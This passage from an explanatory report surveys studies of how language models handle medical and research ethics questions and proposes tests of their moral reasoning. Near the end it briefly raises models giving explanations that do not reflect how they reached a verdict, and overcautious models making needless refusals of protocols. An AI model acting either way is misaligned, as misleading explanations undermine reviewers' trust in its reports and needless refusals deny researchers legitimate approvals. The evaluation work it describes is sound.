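| Gemini 1.5 | 22 of 44 | 0 | 38 of 44 | 0.73 |

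The second set of scores gives little evidence of how the models would handle a new case. Mugu and colleagues revised the prompts using the same 44 cases, stopped when they could not reduce the differences any further, and report no test on fresh cases. In one example of how a revision could work, a teacher brings a 9-year-old girl to the emergency department with a broken elbow that needs surgery, though not urgently. Gemini was first asked whether the surgeon could proceed, and it said yes because surgery was in the girl's interest. The revised question asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority" to proceed, and Gemini said no because a parent or guardian had to consent. The revised question mentioned consent, which Gemini's first answer had overlooked. The first question was ambiguous, though, since a reader could take it as a question about medicine.

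Before the revisions, the three models also agreed with one another almost as well as the physicians did (kappa 0.73), but they disagreed with the physicians. A hospital that checked one model's answers against another's would have found that they mostly agreed, and might have trusted answers that its own doctors rejected.

Newer models agree less on research ethics than on other medical questions. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave 60 original dilemmas, typically about 18 words long, to five models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kappa was 0.55 overall but only 0.18 on the nine research ethics cases that all five models answered, and they were unanimous on just two of those. With so few cases, the 95% interval for that kappa is wide, from −0.11 to 0.41. The study had no reference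 answers, so it can't show which model was right. But when models split on a yes-or-no question, at least one of them must disagree with a committee's answer, whichever it is.

Mitsuyama and colleagues also compared the reasons the models gave in a sample of seven cases where all five had answered no. The main justifications differed materially in two of the seven.

A high correlation can also hide disagreement. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which two older ChatGPT models and 940 people rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better. A model like that might rank protocols in the same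 order as a committee but set a different threshold for approval.

### Consistent values on contested cases

The Mayo Clinic cases mostly had answers that doctors could agree on. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) used 50 cases written to divide doctors. Each case offers two medically reasonable options that serve different values. Twenty-five US physicians chose one option per case. Their agreement was low (kappa 0.244), and in 24 cases neither option got more than 70 percent of the votes. Twelve models answered each case ten times.

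The study's main purpose was to infer what each physician and model cared about from these choices. Each option scores +1 on a value if it promotes that value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. The values are autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. The method then finds the weights that best predict the choices:

log odds of choosing option 1 = sum over the four values of (weight × option 1's score − weight × option 2's score)

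Holding a psychiatric patient against their will promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. A doctor who regularly rejects such options gets a high weight for autonomy. The researchers converted the weights into shares that add up to 100 percent.

Eight of the twelve models had priorities whose distance from the physicians' pooled priorities fell within the range that covers 95 percent of individual physicians. The other four, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy 6 to 13 percent of the total weight, while the physicians gave it 44 percent. An ethics committee would want to know this before asking one of those four models about consent.

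The models were also very consistent. Eleven of the twelve gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases, and the models' answers varied no more on cases that divided the physicians. The study can't establish whether models are more rigid than doctors, because it compares one model's repeated answers with one answer per case from each of 25 physicians. A single doctor asked ten times might be just as consistent. The practical worry is that a hundred committees using one model would all get advice with the same leanings.

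A model whose priorities fall within the physicians' range can still make wrong choices, and two decision-makers with similar weights can disagree about a particular patient. The weights also depend on how the options are labeled. When other physicians relabeled the options, only six of the twelve models kept the same top value, although the ranking of models by distance from the physicians changed much less.

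Ethics review also requires identifying the norms that fit a particular context and applying them correctly, which this method does not measure. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers test moral reasoning, distinguishes this ability from having humanlike values and argues that researchers have concentrated on values. A model could give autonomy the same weight as an experienced committee member does and still not know when a relative may consent for someone with dementia.

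### Moral advice that people prefer

A third group of studies measures whether people like a model's moral advice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 dilemmas from letters to The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of style and had it answer the same letters. In a pilot study, 187 people, including MBA students and a small panel of academics and clergy, judged the advice without knowing who had written it.

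People who rated single pieces of advice found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful, but those who saw both chose GPT-4's 57 percent of the time. The preference was clearest among the general public, who chose GPT-4's advice 59.6 percent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 percent of the time, but only 11 of them made these comparisons, so the result is also compatible with a clear preference for Appiah.

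A second experiment with 642 people tested how much the source mattered. Before seeing any advice, 72.6 percent said they would rather hear from a human expert. Among people who read both answers with the sources labeled, 53.2 percent preferred Appiah's, compared with 46.3 percent without labels.

Usefulness is a poor measure of moral correctness, because a letter writer may find advice useful when it is clear, kind or easy to follow. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 US adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people without knowing which were which. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that the human answers came from undergraduates and attributes the model's apparent superiority to its style. Meincke and colleagues reduced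 both problems by using a professional ethicist and matching the style, and GPT-4 still did well.

In *A moral Turing test*, which used GPT-3.5, people agreed more with moral justifications that they believed a human had written, whether or not one had. If the same bias affects ethics committees, members may dismiss a good objection because they know it came from a model.

Advice columns have a further limitation for ethics review. The person who asks for advice is usually the one who will act on it, and can reject it. Researchers seeking approval would also act on the advice, but the risks would fall on other people, and the researchers might rate a lenient review as very useful.

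### Four views of what models are doing

Some researchers think models can show moral competence and that the models' behavior is the right evidence for it. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, make the most optimistic case. They reanalyzed MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points that a good answer should cover. Strong models cover only about 60 to 75 percent of those points when they answer a dilemma. Zhu and Lazar argue that this comparison is unfair because the philosophers wrote lists while the models wrote essays, so they had models write lists too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 contained 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points.

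The researchers also found that 44 percent of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. After two models rewrote those criteria in more general terms, the average score for models' essays rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86 percent of the philosophers' points with its list, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it had to write an analysis, it scored 53.5 percent to Gemini's 71.9. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models have the relevant moral knowledge, which may be true. But it also suggests that listing considerations is easy and using them is harder. Making the criteria more general could also raise scores by letting vague remarks count as matches. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

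Others hold that current models apply rules and repeat moral language without moral understanding. In an article by UAB Reporter (2026), Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the *Nature* research plan, distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter morally. May does not think current systems have moral competence but says future ones might. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a stricter version of this view, which reserves moral competence for beings with motivation, responsibility and concern for others, a standard that current models do not meet.

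May's version can be tested, and a model could in principle pass. No score on a set of protocols could show that a model cares about participants, so a committee couldn't use the stricter version to tell a good model from a bad one. Human members also sometimes apply rules mechanically, and their committees don't test them for concern. A defender of the stricter version could answer that concern matters most in cases the tests don't cover, because a member who cares about participants has a reason to keep reading after the checklist is complete.

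In their discussion of the "Sephora Kids" proposal, Hey and colleagues call it a category mistake to attribute moral or ethical values to a language model, because models have no intrinsic goals and their output depends heavily on human input. They also warn that people who think of models as having values may hand ethical analysis over to them, which the researchers consider morally dangerous.

Earlier research supports the point about human input. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that very small changes to the labels in a prompt could alter a model's apparent moral preferences. But newer models are steadier. In Chandak and colleagues' study, rewording the value-laden sentences changed fewer than 9 percent of three models' decisions, compared with 3 percent when the researchers repeated the original wording. Priorities that stay stable under rewording and predict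 choices are at least useful to measure, whatever one calls them. Hey and colleagues could accept this and still deny that the priorities belong to the model in the way a doctor's values belong to the doctor. Their warning about outsourcing also doesn't depend on whether models have values, since people could rely too much on a tool they knew had none.

Hey and colleagues prefer to ask how models can best support human deliberation. They see the most promise while researchers are still shaping a project's design, and argue that feedback from review boards tends to focus on compliance. They acknowledge that researchers who use a model may reflect less themselves, but consider the risk low because many researchers now do so little ethical reflection. Terwiesch, who worked on the advice-column study, thinks AI ethics checkers may become as common as spellcheckers, according to Scientific American.

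This view avoids the philosophical dispute, but it needs evidence that models improve deliberation rather than only influence it. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* describes an experiment in which an early ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question. Its advice still affected people's judgments. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm's argument that using AI can more easily make people act as if they had some special intelligence than improve their thinking. A researcher who pastes a model's paragraph about capacity into a protocol might satisfy the committee without having thought about the participants. A model that raises only familiar concerns will also help least with the studies that need the most thought, so the practical question can't entirely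 replace the question of judgment.

### Tests that could separate reasoning from recall

Most existing evaluations can't show which of these views is right. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the papers focused mainly on whether models match human judgments about carefully prepared scenarios. Four kinds of evidence would be more informative.

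Models have probably seen the standard moral test questions along with experts' commentary on them, so May and colleagues call for new questions. For ethics review, researchers could invent a kind of study that no committee has considered. For example, a team might want to train a chatbot on the old messages of people with early dementia, then ask it whether each person would want to stay in a trial after losing capacity. A reviewer would have to consider whether a prediction of someone's wishes can count as consent, and what happens if the chatbot and the family disagree. Mugu and colleagues already discuss a similar proposal for a "digital twin" that would predict the treatment choices of patients who can't decide for themselves. Whoever writes the test should therefore search for close precedents and check that the published arguments don't already supply the answer.

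May and colleagues want tests that make small changes to a case, some that should affect the moral judgment and some that should not. For example, deceiving a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine for a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. In the dementia trial, researchers could first repair all the known problems, then change one sentence about withdrawal.

| Version | Sentence in the protocol | Should the reviewer object? |
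|---|---|---|
| Original | A relative may withdraw the participant at any time. | No |
| Relevant change | A relative may withdraw the participant at any time before the first tablet. | Yes |
| Irrelevant change | A relative may withdraw the participant at any time by phone or letter. | No |

All three versions contain the reassuring words "at any time". In the second, the relative's power ends before the participant is likely to need it, because the disease will cause its damage over the following 18 months. A model that responds only to the familiar phrase would accept all three versions, while one that objects to any added condition would reject both changes. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so 50 such sets from different protocols would give a clear result.

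Testing moral judgment requires both changes that should affect a model's answer and changes that should not. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether the moral features that a model identifies stay the same under changes that should not matter. This avoids using one model to judge another's moral competence, which would assume the ability being tested. But a model could pass by ignoring the details of every case. Chandak and colleagues also reversed the moral content of their cases, and the models changed 23 percent of their decisions. That was well above the rate for rewording, so the models did respond to content. Whether 23 percent is high enough depends on how many of the reversals should have changed the decision.

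*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) argues that researchers must evaluate a model's reasoning directly before making any claim about its ability to reason. A model might write a good explanation for a verdict it reached some other way, so reading the explanation is not enough. In Chandak and colleagues' study, the models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides of a case, but this does not show that those values affected the choice.

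Researchers could test a model's explanation for refusing a protocol by asking which single flaw led to the refusal, repairing that flaw, and submitting the protocol again in a fresh session. They would also submit a version that repairs only a flaw the model had called minor, and resubmit the original to measure how often the verdict changes without any repair. Suppose a model refuses 40 protocols. If it approves 32 with the main flaw repaired and 4 with the minor flaw repaired, its stated reasons predict its verdicts well. If it approves 15 in each case, its stated reasons don't help predict its verdicts.

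A model that only predicts a committee's decisions should disagree with the committee mostly by accident. Correct disagreements would therefore be better evidence of judgment than any amount of agreement. Researchers could collect cases in which a model and a committee disagreed, and ask independent experts whose reasons were stronger without telling them which reasons were the model's.

If a model disagreed with a committee on 60 of 500 applications and the experts sided with the model on 33, the committee would have good reason to reopen those 33 decisions. The test should include needless refusals as well as unsafe approvals, so that an overcautious model gains no advantage. It also needs experts from more than one tradition. May and colleagues warn that moral norms vary between cultures and that no clever test can remove this difficulty. For example, a panel in Boston might uphold an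 objection that a panel in Nairobi or Osaka would reject.
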